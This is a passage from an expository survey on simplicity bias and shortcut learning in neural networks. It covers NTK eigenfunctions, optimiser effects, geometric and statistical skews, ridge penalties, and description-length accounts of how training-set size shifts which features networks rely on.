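*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) uses the same kernel to explain why networks learn shortcuts early and still rely on them after training. The kernel's eigenfunctions are patterns that a very wide network learns independently of one another. With squared-error loss, the remaining error on a pattern after time t is proportional to e^(−ηλt), where λ is now the pattern's eigenvalue, so doubling the eigenvalue halves the learning time. For a linear network on clustered data, patterns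 that belong to larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, and a shortcut shared by most examples creates large clusters.

Learning speed alone would not matter if every pattern caught up in the end. But the final weight on a cluster's pattern is

w = πμ / (σ² + πμ²),

where π is the cluster's share of the data, μ the distance of its centre from zero and σ² its spread. This version assumes that the cluster centres lie at right angles and that all clusters have the same spread. Take μ = 1 and two clusters with 90% and 10% of the data. With a spread of 1, their weights are 0.47 and 0.09, but with a spread of 0.01 they are 0.99 and 0.91. A lasting preference for the shortcut therefore requires examples that vary within their clusters, as photographs do.

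On Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, a pretrained ResNet-18 aligned better with the shortcut labels than with the true ones. But the researchers chose the shortcut labels by hand to match the network's predictions, so this test is weaker evidence than the theory.

### Gradient descent, the loss or the architecture?

Researchers have traced the bias to the optimiser, the loss and the network's architecture. Experiments that change one of these and keep the others fixed give the best evidence about its role.

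*The Rich and the Simple* compares optimisers. In its main data set, one coordinate is a noisy linear feature and the other is a blurred 3-slab. Gradient descent provably aligns every hidden unit with the linear coordinate, which gives a straight boundary. A simplified form of Adam, a widely used optimiser, learns a bent boundary that uses both coordinates. This version of Adam uses only the sign of each gradient, so a small gradient along the slab coordinate changes the weights as much as a large one along the linear coordinate. This removes the advantage that the linear coordinate would otherwise gain in the first gradient step.

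The proof uses a loss under which an example's influence on the gradient never shrinks. Gradient descent still neglects the slab, so gradient starvation, which depends on that influence shrinking, cannot be the only cause of neglect.

The practical gains from Adam varied:

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits with a coloured patch, colours swapped at test | 66.6% | 86.0% |
| MNIST-CIFAR, worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
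| MNIST-CIFAR, worst group after refitting the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Synthetic yes-or-no features | 89.6% | 97.9% |

Even with Adam, the network failed on most MNIST-CIFAR images in the worst group, so changing the optimiser weakens the bias but does not remove it. With SGD, the network did far worse than Kirichenko and colleagues' results would suggest for the same 95% agreement between digit and label, so other details of training matter too. When the simple feature predicted the label perfectly, changing the optimiser made no difference in Shah and colleagues' tests, and Adam did not help in Pezeshki and colleagues' half-moon example.

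Squared-error loss can produce this bias too, so cross-entropy is not the only cause. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* proves that as the penalty in spectral decoupling grows, a linear network's boundary approaches the one that squared-error loss would give, which still favours the shortcut. A small ReLU network behaved the same way. Controlling the margin can reduce the bias, as it did on Waterbirds, but part of the bias comes simply from fitting the labels.

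Evidence that the architecture favours simple functions comes from untrained networks. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney and colleagues found that ReLU networks with random weights almost always compute simple functions, whatever their depth or weight scale. With sine or bell-shaped activations, the functions become much more complex as the weights grow, as they did in Mingard and colleagues' tanh networks. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues had earlier shown that networks with random weights generalise well if they happen to fit the training data. Teney and colleagues reproduced this result with squared-error loss, but not with an architecture designed to have no preference between low and high frequencies. In these experiments, good generalisation required a suitable architecture but not gradient descent or cross-entropy loss.

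They also trained networks on images in which both a digit and a band of colour predicted the label. They made the untrained networks' functions simpler or more complex by multiplying the inputs to each activation function by a constant. Networks that preferred simple functions relied on the colour. Accuracy on the digit was highest for networks with an intermediate preference and fell again for networks that preferred more complex functions. The learned activation functions in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* likewise changed which half of an image a network used.

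The first-gradient derivation also depends on the architecture, so which feature counts as simple depends partly on the network. If each hidden unit has a symmetric, bell-shaped activation and no offset, the network gives the same output for x and −x. It can therefore compute the XOR but cannot use a linear feature.

These findings are compatible, and Teney and colleagues say that theirs do not refute earlier work on gradient descent. The architecture makes some functions easy to find, the optimiser affects how far these get ahead of the others during training, and the loss affects how much gradient remains for learning the others. None of these experiments varies all three on the same natural images, so how much each contributes on such images is still unknown.

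## Is simplicity what makes models rely on correlations that break?

Simplicity is one reason why models rely on spurious features, but models also rely on them when they are no simpler than the core features. Shah and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that spurious features are simpler than core ones. Later measurements support this assumption for several image collections but not for every kind of data. Theoretical work shows that models can fail in the same way when the two features are equally simple, because common training methods favour small weights and stop after a finite time.

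### Are spurious features simpler in real data?

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, measure difficulty by prediction depth, the number of layers a trained network takes to reach a stable answer. After each layer, they label an image by a vote among the 29 training images with the most similar internal representations. The prediction depth is the layer after which this vote no longer changes, so easy data sets have a low average depth.

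One of their tests uses chest X-rays, in which the spurious feature occurs naturally. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a visible drain predicts the diagnosis but doesn't help identify untreated patients. In a 121-layer network, the average depth was 53 when every patient with a collapsed lung had a drain, and 75 when none did. A network trained on the whole collection ranked a random sick patient above a random healthy one 94% of the time if the sick patient had a drain, and 74% otherwise. The drain therefore seems to be the easier feature, although treated and untreated lungs may also look different.

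They found a similar pattern in photographs of cows, mostly on grass, and birds, mostly on water. Many images had a depth of only one layer, and heat maps showed that this layer relied mainly on the background. When the backgrounds were swapped, the model's accuracy was 59.9%, compared with 80.2% for a model trained on balanced backgrounds.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) separated the core and spurious parts of images by hand and compared the network's outputs for each during training. The outputs for the spurious parts settled much faster. This is weaker evidence about simplicity, because learning speed also depends on how strongly a feature correlates with the label.

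In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) define a simple feature as a direction in which the data vary a lot. They fitted a linear classifier to the final-layer representations of trained networks, with and without whitening. Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, which removes the classifier's preference for high-variance directions. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points, and it also helped significantly on CelebA. This suggests that the spurious features in both datasets lie partly in high-variance directions. But the networks had already trained on these images, so the variances also reflect what the networks learned.

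The result was different for MultiNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious feature is a negation word in the second sentence. Whitening made the classifier rely on lower-variance directions but did not significantly change its accuracy on the worst group. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words are perhaps not simple, and that a classifier might need them. Removing a "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so the spurious feature is also part of the core feature.

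*FiLoRA* (2026) reports another exception in data that combine several media, including MM-IMDb, which pairs film posters with plot summaries, and RAVDESS, which contains recordings of actors expressing emotions. In a model's internal representations, core features alone and spurious features alone separated the labels almost equally well, and in several cases the spurious features did at least as well. Separability is closer to predictivity than to simplicity, but these results do not suggest a large difference in difficulty between core and spurious features.

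It is hard to judge from benchmarks how often spurious features are simpler than core ones in general. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found that the benchmarks commonly used to test remedies tend to have spurious features that are much simpler than the core ones. Researchers choose such data sets because networks fail on them, so they are not a random sample of real tasks.

### When the spurious feature is the complex one

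Murali and colleagues also reversed the usual order of difficulty, making the spurious feature harder to learn than the core one. They stacked two images, both of which matched the label in every training example, and called the top one spurious and the bottom one core. After training a ResNet-18, they blanked out the top image and measured accuracy. The images included clothing from Fashion-MNIST and handwritten Japanese characters from Kuzushiji-MNIST.

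| Spurious image (average depth) | Core image (average depth) | Accuracy with the core image alone |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digit (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.0% |
| MNIST digit (2.2) | Japanese character (5.0) | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-10 photograph (6.8) | Japanese character (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Japanese character, with a white patch in one class (1.1) | MNIST digit (2.2) | 68.8% |
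| CIFAR-10 photograph (6.8) | MNIST digit (2.2) | 99.5% |

When the spurious image was harder, the network almost ignored it, even though the image predicted the label perfectly. The same simplicity bias that made networks fail in Shah and colleagues' experiments protected them here. In the fifth row, where the difference in depth was smallest, results varied widely with the starting weights. A complex spurious feature can still do harm if there is enough training data to learn it, which the next section covers.

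Difficulty also depends on the network. Suppose every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. A fully connected network can use the patch's position, but a Deep Sets network cannot, because it processes the pieces of an image but ignores their positions. Murali and colleagues therefore call the patch harmful for the first network and benign for the second.

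### Failure with little or no difference in complexity

Qiu and colleagues tested a spurious feature much closer in difficulty to the core one than digits are to photographs. They stacked photographs of cats or dogs, the core feature, with photographs of cars or trucks, the spurious feature, all from CIFAR-10. When the vehicle was unrelated to the label in training, the network classified 85% of balanced test images correctly. When the vehicle agreed with the label in 95% of training images, accuracy fell to 69%. The vehicles are probably still easier to tell apart than the animals.

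Their theory suggests why a small difference in complexity can be enough. Once a network makes the best use of a spurious feature that agrees with the label in a share p of examples, the gradient towards the core feature is multiplied by 4p(1 − p). At 95% agreement, only 19% of the gradient is left. The spurious feature has to be learned first, but how much it then slows learning of the core feature depends on p, not on the difference in complexity.

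Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, removed the complexity gap altogether. Earlier explanations had relied on one of two obstacles. In some, the core feature was noisy, so even the best classifier for the training distribution would use the spurious one. In others, including Shah and colleagues' account, the core feature needed a more complex boundary. Nagarajan and colleagues looked for failures in tasks where a linear boundary on the core feature is always right, while the spurious feature is right only some of the time. They call a task easy to learn if it meets five conditions:

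- The core feature predicts the label perfectly in every distribution.
- The core feature has the same distribution in training and at test.
- The core and spurious features are independent once the label is known.
- The spurious feature takes only two values in training, such as 1 and −1.
- The input lists the two features separately instead of mixing them.

Each condition rules out a more obvious cause of failure. Pairing a core feature that predicts the label perfectly with a spurious one that predicts it imperfectly is still a standard setting, and *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) calls it "one of the most canonical cases".

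In the simplest such task, each feature is a single number, and the only possible inputs are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). If the first number equals the label, the maximum-margin classifier depends on that number alone, however strong the spurious correlation is. Margin theory therefore seems to predict that a linear classifier will be robust.

On real images, simplicity is not what makes models rely on correlations that break. Nagarajan and colleagues split MNIST into two classes, the digits 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and turned each image into enough random features for a linear boundary to separate the classes. They then added one spurious number to each image's features, which agreed with the label in a chosen share of the training images and in none of the test images. As they raised that share from 50% to 100%, the maximum-margin classifier's test accuracy fell. They found similar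 results in a similar test with CIFAR-10.

### The geometric skew

The four-point task leaves out the variation among real examples. Some images lie close to the boundary that the core feature would give, and a classifier needs large weights to give them a margin of 1. A large group is more likely than a small one to include such images.

Suppose that the core feature is one number whose sign always matches the label. The hardest example in the majority group has a core value of size 0.2. The minority group is small and happens to contain no example that hard, so its hardest has a core value of size 1. A classifier that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 5, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. If it also gives the spurious feature a weight s, the core weight w only has to satisfy

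0.2w + s ≥ 1 for the hardest majority example,

w − s ≥ 1 for the hardest minority example.

The smallest weights that do this are w = 1.67 and s = 0.67. Their squares sum to 3.2, compared with 25 for the core feature alone, so the maximum-margin classifier uses both features. On a new positive example with a core value of 0.2 and a spurious value of −1, the classifier outputs 0.2 × 1.67 − 0.67 = −0.33, which is wrong. It makes the same mistake on every example with a reversed spurious feature and a core value smaller than 0.4, although the core feature alone would classify them all correctly.

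Nagarajan and colleagues state this argument for core features with any number of coordinates. Let r be the norm (overall size) of the smallest core weights that fit the minority examples, divided by the norm of the smallest core weights that fit all the examples. They call the gap between these two norms the geometric skew. If the spurious feature is 1 or −1, its weight s in the maximum-margin classifier satisfies, apart from small correction terms,

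1 − 2√r ≤ s ≤ 1/r − 1.

For r = 0.04, the spurious weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the spurious feature then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to misclassify any example with a margin of 1. As r approaches 1, the upper bound forces the spurious weight towards zero. For values in between, the bounds are loose, and the lower bound is useless once r reaches 0.25.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the norm grew with the number of training examples. Nagarajan and colleagues did not prove that it must, but they suspect it grows because larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. The geometric skew does not require the large shortcut or the noise coordinates used in Puli and colleagues' later proof.

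The evidence for neural networks is less direct. Nagarajan and colleagues added a coloured line to CIFAR-10 images. The line's colour correlated with the class only in training, and a ResNet lost at least 10 percentage points of accuracy at test. They attribute this to the same cause, since the ResNet needs larger weights to fit more of the images. In another experiment, most training photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no correlation between tint and animal. Accuracy still fell by at least 20 points when all the test images were green. They trace this to a correlation that a person looking at the images would not notice, between the label and part of the difference between two colour channels.

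### The statistical skew

A linear classifier trained by gradient descent reaches the maximum-margin solution only in the limit of infinite training time. This leads to a second kind of failure, even in the four-point task.

Suppose that the spurious feature agrees with the label in a share p = 0.9 of examples. At the first step, the spurious weight grows 2p − 1 = 0.8 times as much as the core weight. With the loss e^(−y f(x)), which behaves much like cross-entropy here, it then levels off at

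½ ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.10,

where the pulls of the two groups balance, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis. The core weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time. The spurious weight is about 17% of the core weight after a time of 1,000, measured as steps multiplied by step size, and still 8% after a time of 1,000,000.

Nagarajan and colleagues proved that this slow decline, in proportion to 1/ln t, occurs in every easy-to-learn task without a geometric skew. The remaining reliance increases with p and is zero at p = 0.5. They call this the statistical skew.

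In the four-point task, the leftover spurious weight causes no mistakes, since the core weight is larger. It does harm when the spurious feature takes larger values at test than in training, or when the core feature is weak in some examples.

A network trained on real images probably suffers from both skews, so Nagarajan and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate the statistical one. Their control set had two copies of every image, one in which the spurious feature agreed with the label and one in which it disagreed. They then duplicated the agreeing copies until they outnumbered the disagreeing ones ten to one. Duplicates add no new points, so they leave the maximum-margin solution unchanged, but they change the average gradient.

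The networks trained on the unbalanced set were more vulnerable when the size and correlation of the spurious feature changed at test time. This held for a fully connected network on two-class MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, although the CIFAR-10 experiment used only 5,000 distinct images and overall accuracy was low. Both sets had the same images and spurious feature, so a difference in complexity cannot explain why one network relied on that feature more than the other.

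Nagarajan and colleagues also proved that, conversely, a linear classifier trained on an easy-to-learn task does not rely on the spurious feature if neither skew is present. They do not extend this result to harder tasks or deep networks, where they expect other kinds of failure as well.

### The penalty that is best in distribution

The maximum-margin solution favours small weights implicitly. Ridge regression does so explicitly, by adding a penalty to the squared error. It chooses the weights w that minimise

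(1/n) Σᵢ (f(zᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²,

where f(z) = w · z is the prediction for input z, n is the number of examples and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, analyse what this penalty does to spurious features. Each input consists of a core part x and a spurious part s. The label is a linear function of x plus noise, so s has no effect on it, but s is correlated with x.

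They measure reliance on the spurious part by

C = Cov(f(x̃, s), y),

the covariance between the true label y and the model's output after they replace x with an independent draw x̃. This is like Shah and colleagues' randomisation, applied to the core feature. If the model ignores s, its output no longer has any relation to y, and C is zero. A positive C means that the model still predicts the label to some extent from the spurious part.

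Without a penalty, and with enough examples for a unique solution, C is zero on average over the label noise, because ordinary least squares recovers the true weights apart from random error and the true weights on s are zero. A penalty usually makes C positive, but it also reduces the effect of noise on the weights, so a moderate penalty lowers the error on new data from the same distribution.

Bombari and Mondelli proved that as the penalty increases from zero, the in-distribution error first falls and later rises, while C starts at zero and is still rising when the error is lowest. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, uncorrelated core coordinates with unit variance, and many more examples than input coordinates. A penalty slightly smaller than the one with the lowest error would reduce the model's reliance on the spurious part, but would make it less accurate in-distribution.

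A case with two features shows the size of the effect. Let both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and let the true weights be w* = (1, 0). In large samples, the fitted weights are approximately

w = (Σ + τI)^(−1) Σw*,

where Σ is the covariance matrix, I is the identity matrix and τ is the effective penalty, which depends on λ, Σ and the number of examples. With τ = 0.5, the weights are (0.53, 0.25). The core weight is 0.47 too low and the spurious weight 0.25 too high. While the correlation holds, these two mistakes partly cancel out, and the excess error is

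0.47² + 0.25² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.47 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09.

Once the features are independent, the last term disappears and the excess error is 0.28, about three times as high.

| Effective penalty τ | Core weight | Spurious weight | Excess error, correlation 0.8 | Excess error, features independent | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.11 |
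| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.19 |

The table leaves out the error due to label noise, which is why a penalty of zero looks best. C peaks at τ = 0.6, so it is still rising at 0.5.

Using the spurious feature helps while the correlation lasts. With the core feature alone and the same effective penalty, the weight would be 0.67 and the excess error 0.11 in both settings. Adding the spurious feature lowers the error to 0.09 in the first setting but raises it to 0.28 in the second. The penalty applies to squared weights, so it is smaller for two moderate weights on correlated features than for one large weight. The model can therefore use both features even if neither is simpler than the other.

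How much the model relies on the spurious part still depends on that part's variance. In a test with CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks, Bombari and Mondelli whitened the background to different degrees, which spread its variation more evenly across directions. With less whitening, the model relied more on the background and had lower in-distribution error.

Removing the penalty does not solve the problem in large networks. Two-layer networks trained on coloured digits and on CIFAR-10 relied on the spurious part even when the penalty was close to zero. Bombari and Mondelli explain this with a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed. They proved that if this layer is wide enough, training without a penalty gives nearly the same predictions as ridge regression with a positive penalty. The size of this hidden penalty depends on the activation function. It was large enough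 to produce clear reliance on the spurious part with tanh, but not with an almost linear activation.

### Does a preference for small weights count as simplicity bias?

It does if simplicity means high variance. Holstege and colleagues call the maximum-margin classifier's preference a simplicity bias because the squared size of its weights equals

Σₖ vₖ² / λₖ,

where λₖ is now the variance of the data along direction k and vₖ is the classifier's weight on that direction after whitening. Relying on a low-variance direction is therefore expensive.

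In the ridge example, the sum of the two features has high variance (λₖ = 1.8) and their difference has low variance (λₖ = 0.2). The true rule uses only the core feature, which is half the sum plus half the difference. With τ = 0.5, ridge regression keeps 78% of the sum part but only 29% of the difference part, which gives the weights of 0.53 and 0.25. By this definition, the fitted rule is simpler than the true one, even though neither feature is simpler than the other.

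For some networks, a preference for small weights is close to a preference for short programs. In *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, Musat (2026) studied looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, with weights stored at a fixed precision. He proved that the smallest weight norm with which such a network can compute a function grows in proportion to K / log K, where K is the length of the shortest program for that function. The result holds only in the limit of long programs, so it does not show which of two short linear rules is simpler.

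The measure in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) gives the opposite answer for such rules. It encodes each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 (1/10) has a shorter code than the smaller number 0.02234 (1117/50,000). By this measure, the true weights (1, 0) are much simpler than (0.53, 0.25), and the ridge penalty makes the rule more complex. Shah and colleagues' measure, the number of linear pieces in a classifier's boundary, does not distinguish the two rules, since a classifier based on either would have a boundary with one piece. The size of the weights also depends on the scale of each feature, as with Puli and colleagues' enlarged shortcut, but the number of linear pieces does not.

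A preference for small weights therefore counts as simplicity bias under some definitions but not under Shah and colleagues'. This weakens one part of their explanation of failures under distribution shift, because accuracy can fall even if the spurious feature is not simpler, as their third premise requires it to be. If a network fails when a correlation breaks, we cannot conclude that it relied on the simpler feature, because a geometric skew, unfinished training or a weight penalty could have had the same effect.

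Their explanation is still the better one when a model ignores the core feature completely. In the tests by Nagarajan and colleagues and in the ridge example, the model also used the core feature, but not enough. In most of Murali and colleagues' tests on stacked images with an easier spurious half, accuracy fell to chance. However, the spurious half also matched the label in every training example, which makes any failure worse.

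Measuring how much simplicity contributes requires varying it while keeping the correlation fixed. Qiu and colleagues did this with photographs of cars and trucks as the core feature, which agreed with the spurious feature in 95% of examples throughout. They paired the photographs first with zeros and ones, then with sevens and nines, which are harder to tell apart, and finally with dresses and coats. The harder the spurious feature was, the less it affected the network's final performance. Simplicity therefore has its own effect in stacked images, but neither this experiment nor Murali and colleagues' X-ray study separates that effect from other causes in natural photographs.

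## How does the amount of training data change the answer?

The experiments with stacked images compared features at only one training set size. With more data, a network may switch to a different feature, which can make it more or less robust to distribution shift. Marty and colleagues explain this by treating learning as compression. A complex feature takes many bits to describe, but only once, while a less predictive feature adds extra bits for every example. As the data grow, a complex but more predictive feature therefore becomes more likely to give the shortest total description. The Occam bound similarly allows longer descriptions when there are more examples.

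### The two-part objective

Suppose a sender wants to transmit the labels of N training examples to a receiver who already has the inputs. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a model p, using L(p) bits, and then encodes the labels with the model's predictions. A label to which the model gives probability p(y | x) takes −log₂ p(y | x) bits. The total is

L(p) + Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

On average, each label takes H + D(p) bits. H is the entropy of the label given the input, which is the number of bits that even a perfect model would need. D(p) is the model's excess, which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the model's. The expected total is then L(p) + N·H + N·D(p). The middle term is the same for every model, so the shortest description belongs to the model with the smallest

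L(p) + N·D(p).

If model 1 is simpler and model 2 more predictive, the preferred model changes at

N = (L₂ − L₁) / (D₁ − D₂).

There is no such point if the simpler model is also the more predictive one. In the cow-and-camel example, the background rule is both simpler and more predictive, so more photographs from the same distribution would never make the shape rule the better choice.

### Three candidate models

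Marty and colleagues assume that the training data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, and that the spurious feature's relation to the label differs between them. They compare three models:

- The spurious model uses a simple spurious feature and its average relation to the label across the environments.
- The robust model uses only core features.
- The Bayes-optimal model uses everything in the input. It works out from details which environment an example comes from, then applies the relations that hold there.

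If one zoo keeps its camels on grass, for example, a model that recognises the zoo's fence can reverse the background rule for that zoo's photographs. This model takes more bits than either of the others because it has to store what each environment looks like, but it also predicts best on the training distribution.

The spurious model can fail as soon as the mix of environments changes. If the Bayes-optimal model's cues identify the environment with certainty, it stays accurate under any mix of the training environments, but it fails on a new zoo whose fence was not in the training data.

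### An invented example

The following numbers are made up to show how the preferred model changes. The spurious model takes 100 bits and has an excess of 0.20 bits per example. The robust model takes 1,100 bits and has an excess of 0.05, and the Bayes-optimal model takes 21,100 bits and has no excess.

| Training examples | Spurious model | Robust model | Bayes-optimal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | **300 bits** | 1,150 bits | 21,100 bits |
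| 10,000 | 2,100 bits | **1,600 bits** | 21,100 bits |
| 100,000 | 20,100 bits | **6,100 bits** | 21,100 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 200,100 bits | 51,100 bits | **21,100 bits** |

The learner switches from the spurious model to the robust one at 1,000 / 0.15, or about 6,700 examples, and from the robust model to the Bayes-optimal one at 20,000 / 0.05 = 400,000. With fewer than 6,700 examples, simplicity bias harms robustness because the learner uses the spurious feature. Between the two switches, the bias helps by keeping the learner from using complex cues that will not hold in a new environment. Collecting more data therefore improves robustness if it moves the learner past the first switch, but passing the second reduces it.

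In-distribution accuracy does not reveal the second switch. The excess falls from 0.20 to 0.05 to 0 as the training data grow, so the model keeps improving on held-out data from the training distribution, even when it switches from the core features to cues that only work in known environments.

The range can also be empty, meaning that no amount of data leads the learner to the robust model. If the robust model took more than 15,850 bits and the other numbers stayed the same, the learner would switch directly from the spurious model to the Bayes-optimal one at 105,000 examples.

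### Estimating a model's description length

To test the theory on real networks, Marty and colleagues estimated L(p) with prequential coding, which Blier and Ollivier applied to deep networks in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018). A sender and a receiver agree in advance on a network, its starting weights and a training procedure, so the sender never has to transmit any weights. The sender encodes the first block of labels with the untrained network, and both sides then train the network on that block. The sender uses the trained network to encode the next block, and the process repeats until all the labels are encoded. With this method, Blier and Ollivier compressed the MNIST labels to 4,100 bits, about 2% of their original length.

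By the end, the receiver has all the labels and can train the final network without further information. The code has therefore transmitted both the labels and the model. Subtracting the bits that the labels would take under the final model p_N leaves an estimate for the model alone:

L(p_N) ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)],

where pᵢ is the network trained on the examples before the i-th. Suppose that labels take 1 bit each for the first 100 examples, 0.5 bits for the next 900 and 0.1 bits from then on. The model's estimated length is 100 × 0.9 + 900 × 0.4 = 450 bits. By this measure, a simple feature is one that the network learns from few examples.

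*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the same subtraction and describes it as useful but not rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives it a firmer basis. The paper proves that the result of the subtraction is, on average, at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, in a code that gives short descriptions to weights the training procedure often produces. The proof requires the network to fit the training labels well without memorising them so completely that its weights reveal them. Nobody can check this condition directly for a real network. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the description length, while the predicted switching points depend on the difference between two such estimates.

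Yang and colleagues also computed this quantity for 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10. Its correlation with the gap between training and test error was 0.92, so it seems relevant to generalisation in the iid setting.

### The test on coloured digits

Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit is 5 or higher. The digit's shape is the core feature. Each image comes from one of two environments. In the first, low digits are green and high digits are red, while in the second the colours are reversed. Some images also have a watermark, a column of 32 pixels whose pattern comes from a bank specific to the environment. The patterns are random, so a network has to memorise them to tell the environments apart.

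They built one data set for each end of the range:

| | Colour or shape | Shape or watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the two environments | 75% and 25% | 50% each |
| Labels flipped at random | None | 15% |
| Watermarks | None | 50 patterns per environment |
| Simpler rule | Colour, 75% accurate | Shape, 85% accurate |
| More predictive rule | Shape, 100% accurate | Watermark and colour, 100% accurate |
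| Excess of the simpler rule | 0.81 bits per image | 0.61 bits per image |

In the second data set, colour alone does not help predict the label because the relationships between colour and label in the two environments cancel out. But the colours follow the labels even where the labels have been flipped, so a network that recognises the watermark can predict the label from the colour without error.

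Marty and colleagues estimated the model bits for one feature by training networks on data in which they had shuffled all the other features. They measured the average bits per label on held-out images from the original distribution. They also included partly trained versions of each model as candidates, such as one that recognises only the rough shape of a digit. Their prediction at each N was the candidate with the shortest total description.

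Separately, they trained new networks on data sets of many sizes, with all the features present, and measured which features the networks used. In one test, only one feature predicted the label. In another, they shuffled one feature across the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy, a method similar to Shah and colleagues' randomised accuracy. The observed switching point is the data size at which shuffling the second feature starts to reduce accuracy more than shuffling the first.

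On the first data set, the networks switched from relying on colour to relying on shape as the training set grew. On the second, they relied on shape most at intermediate training-set sizes, then switched to the watermark at larger ones. Both switches happened at about the predicted sizes.

Marty and colleagues then varied the features' predictivity and the number of watermarks. Networks stopped relying on colour after fewer examples when it predicted the label less well, and they needed more examples to switch away from shape when there were more watermarks. The switching formula predicts that, all else equal, a network will rely on a colour that is 98% predictive for about five times as many examples as on one that is 80% predictive. Across all configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

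This result strongly supports the trade-off, but the prediction isn't independent of the networks, because the model bits come from training the same kind of network on each feature alone. The result therefore shows that we can predict which of two competing features a network will use from how quickly it learns each one separately. It does not show that networks minimise description length in any code we could write down without training them.

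The networks also switched features more gradually than the theory predicted. The theory predicts a sudden change because each candidate model uses only one type of feature, but around the switching point the networks used both types to some extent. Marty and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks often have several partly predictive features that interact, and in such tasks there may be no single point where one feature replaces another.

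The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and the images were simple and partly artificial. Each point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch, so the method takes a lot of compute for larger models. Nobody yet knows whether there is a range of robust data sizes for natural photographs, or where it would begin and end.

### The same trade-off in small transformers

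The switch at the upper end of the range also appears in a different kind of experiment. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on mixtures of similar tasks. In one setting, the training data came from D urns, each with its own proportions of coloured balls. The transformer received a series of draws from one urn and predicted the next ball.

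It can do this in two ways. It can count the balls drawn so far, which works for any urn, or it can memorise the D urns and work out which one it is seeing. Memorising predicts better on the training urns but takes a longer description, and it fails on new urns. Wurgaft and colleagues predict the log odds that the transformer memorises as

γ N^(1−α) ΔL − ΔC,

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much worse the counting rule predicts on the training urns, and ΔC depends on how much more complex the memorising rule is. They estimated complexity with file compressors and fitted only three constants, including γ and α. In this and two other settings, the predicted balance between the two strategies had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the observed one.

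For intermediate numbers of urns, the transformers first counted and later switched to memorising, as the formula predicts. With more urns the switch came later, and the delay grew faster than the number of urns. With α = 0.5, for example, doubling ΔC quadruples the training needed. Wider networks memorised more readily, so the range may end sooner for larger models.

In this formula, the evidence for the better-fitting rule grows more slowly than the number of examples, whereas Marty and colleagues' formula for coloured digits counts every example in full. If the slower growth is typical, their formula would place the second switch too early.

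### More varied training environments

A second way to change the data is to collect it from more places. Marty and colleagues expect this to lower the number of examples needed for the first switch. If a spurious feature's relation to the label differs between environments, mixing the environments makes the feature less predictive on average, which raises its excess bits. But adding environments also gives the network new features to recognise.

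In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that the harm from adding a second source of training data can outweigh the benefit. They trained networks to predict nine yes-or-no diagnostic labels from chest X-rays. In each comparison, they trained one network on images from one hospital system and another on images from two, then tested both networks on patients from both systems. Adding the second system lowered accuracy on the worst-performing combination of hospital and diagnosis in 47 of 108 comparisons, or about 43%. When they kept the total number of images the same, this happened in 51% of comparisons.

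The reason is that diseases are more common in some hospitals than others. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in one collection and 1.3% in another, so knowing the source helps to predict the diagnosis. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the groups that a guess based on the hospital would get right and fell for the others. The networks also learned hospital-specific signals so easily that their internal representations could often be used to distinguish hospitals that were not in the training data. Unlike the random watermarks, these cues seem to take few bits to learn, so simplicity bias would give little protection against them, even with modest amounts of data.

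Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied which kinds of variety help. Their networks turn camera images, and in most cases written instructions, into robot movements. Large robot data sets combine many smaller ones, each with its own tasks and camera positions, so the camera angle can reveal the task. For two sub-datasets with no viewpoints or tasks in common, they measure the link between viewpoint and task, on a scale from 0 to 1, as

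4 / (C + 4),

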